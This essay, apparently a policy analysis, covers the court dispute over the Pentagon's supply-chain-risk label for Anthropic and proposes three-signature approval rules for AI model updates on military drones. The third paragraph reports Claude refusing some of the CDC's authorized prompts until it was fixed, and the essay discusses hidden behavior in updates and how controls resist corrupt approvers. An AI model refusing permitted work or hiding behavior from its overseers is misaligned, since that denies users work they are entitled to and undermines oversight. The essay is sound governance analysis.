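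On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., voted two to one to uphold a separate designation. The majority found that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to keep it from doing authorized work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that this law covers manipulation for any motive, including a noble one. Anthropic had said it had no remote "kill switch", but the judges answered that it shapes each new version through training and the department can't use old versions forever. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law covered deceptive acts, not a contractor's open enforcement of limits on its product.

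On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. On November 20, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear it. The designation upheld in Washington remains in force for now.

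The evidence suggests that a supplier in Anthropic's position has little power over a model already deployed but considerable power over the next one. The Pentagon has reason to worry about updates, because no known test can rule out hidden behavior. A supplier can also block authorized work unintentionally. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used a commercial version of Claude that refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. But the worry about updates applies to every supplier, so switching suppliers doesn't remove it.

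A military force can limit its AI suppliers' power by keeping the signing keys itself, storing older approved models and buying from at least two companies. It would still depend on them for improvements. The nuclear weapons laboratories, by contrast, work for the government, although the Energy Department still has to guard against malicious parts from the laboratories' suppliers.

### One update, three signatures

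Suppose drones accept new weights only if three approvers have signed the update with separate keys. The operator, a military commander, confirms that the force needs the update. An independent safety office tests it and looks for sabotage. A civilian official, confirmed by the legislature for a fixed term, checks whether it changes whom or where the drones may attack. Each approver gets the files directly from the supplier and computes the hash on its own equipment, so none can show the others a clean file and sign a different one.

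A single corrupt approver can't install a bad model under this rule, but he can block a good one. Suppose each approver has a 1 percent chance of being corrupt, independently of the others, and that corrupt approvers work together:

| Signatures needed | Chance that corrupt approvers can install a bad update | Chance that they can block a good one |
|---|---|---|
| One named approver | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
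| Any two of the three | About 1 in 3,400 | About 1 in 3,400 |
| All three | 1 in a million | About 1 in 34 |

Requiring all three signatures for new weights is safer than requiring any two, because two would let the operator and the civilian official approve them without the safety office. It is also safer to give each approver a deputy with a separate key, who can act if the approver dies or loses contact. An approver who refuses to sign should have to give reasons to the other two and to a legislative committee, so that a corrupt refusal doesn't stay hidden.

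The one-in-a-million figure also depends on the approvers being independent. If all three rely on the same test report, one corrupt tester can mislead them all by rigging it.

### A corrupt head of government

The three signatures offer little protection if one person can dismiss all three approvers. In October 1973, Nixon ordered his attorney general to fire the prosecutor investigating him. The attorney general resigned instead and his deputy also refused, but the next official in line carried out the order that evening.

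A replacement's key could therefore stay invalid for 30 days, while the drones keep accepting the deputy's. The system would notify the legislature as soon as anyone removed an approver. A president who dismissed the deputies too would have to wait a month for the replacements' keys to become valid, and the legislature would know about the dismissals. The law could also protect the civilian official from dismissal without cause, or put one key outside the executive branch. The US Constitution probably would not allow either arrangement for weapons under the president's command.

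Even without an update, a corrupt leader could send drones running an approved model to the capital and order them to strike armored vehicles, which might belong to army units defending the legislature. To prevent this, the certified gate that controls each weapon could block all strikes on home territory unless the three approvers had signed a temporary exception. This would slow the response to a real invasion.

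He could also order mechanics to replace the gates and the chips that check signatures. No code can stop the owner of a machine from rebuilding it, but rebuilding 2,000 drones would take many people a long time, and some of them might refuse or reveal the order.

### An urgent fix in wartime

Suppose that at 2 a.m. an operator learns that drones are classifying friendly trucks under new camouflage nets as enemy armored vehicles. Waiting for three signatures could cost lives. But the first step is to stop the strikes, and that shouldn't need three signatures. Different changes can have different rules:

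| Change | Who must sign | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend a model | Any one approver | 24 hours, unless a second approver agrees |
| Return to an older approved model | The operator | Only models that nobody has withdrawn |
| Change a setting within certified limits | The operator | One mission |
| Install new weights in an emergency | The operator and the safety office | 100 drones for 72 hours |
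| Install new weights normally, or widen the certified limits | All three | None beyond the usual trial on a few drones |

The operator suspends the model at 2:10. If a quick test shows that the previous model recognizes the trucks, the operator switches to it at 2:30. By noon, the supplier has retrained the suspended model. Twenty test machines that each process ten images a second can run three million images in about four hours. The main obstacle is the search for sabotage. The safety office has far too little time for it, so the emergency approval covers only 100 drones.

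The civilian official receives an automatic notice and can cancel the approval. If he does nothing, it expires after 72 hours and the drones return to the older model. The drones would reject a second emergency approval without his signature, so the operator and the safety office could not keep renewing it without him for the rest of the war.
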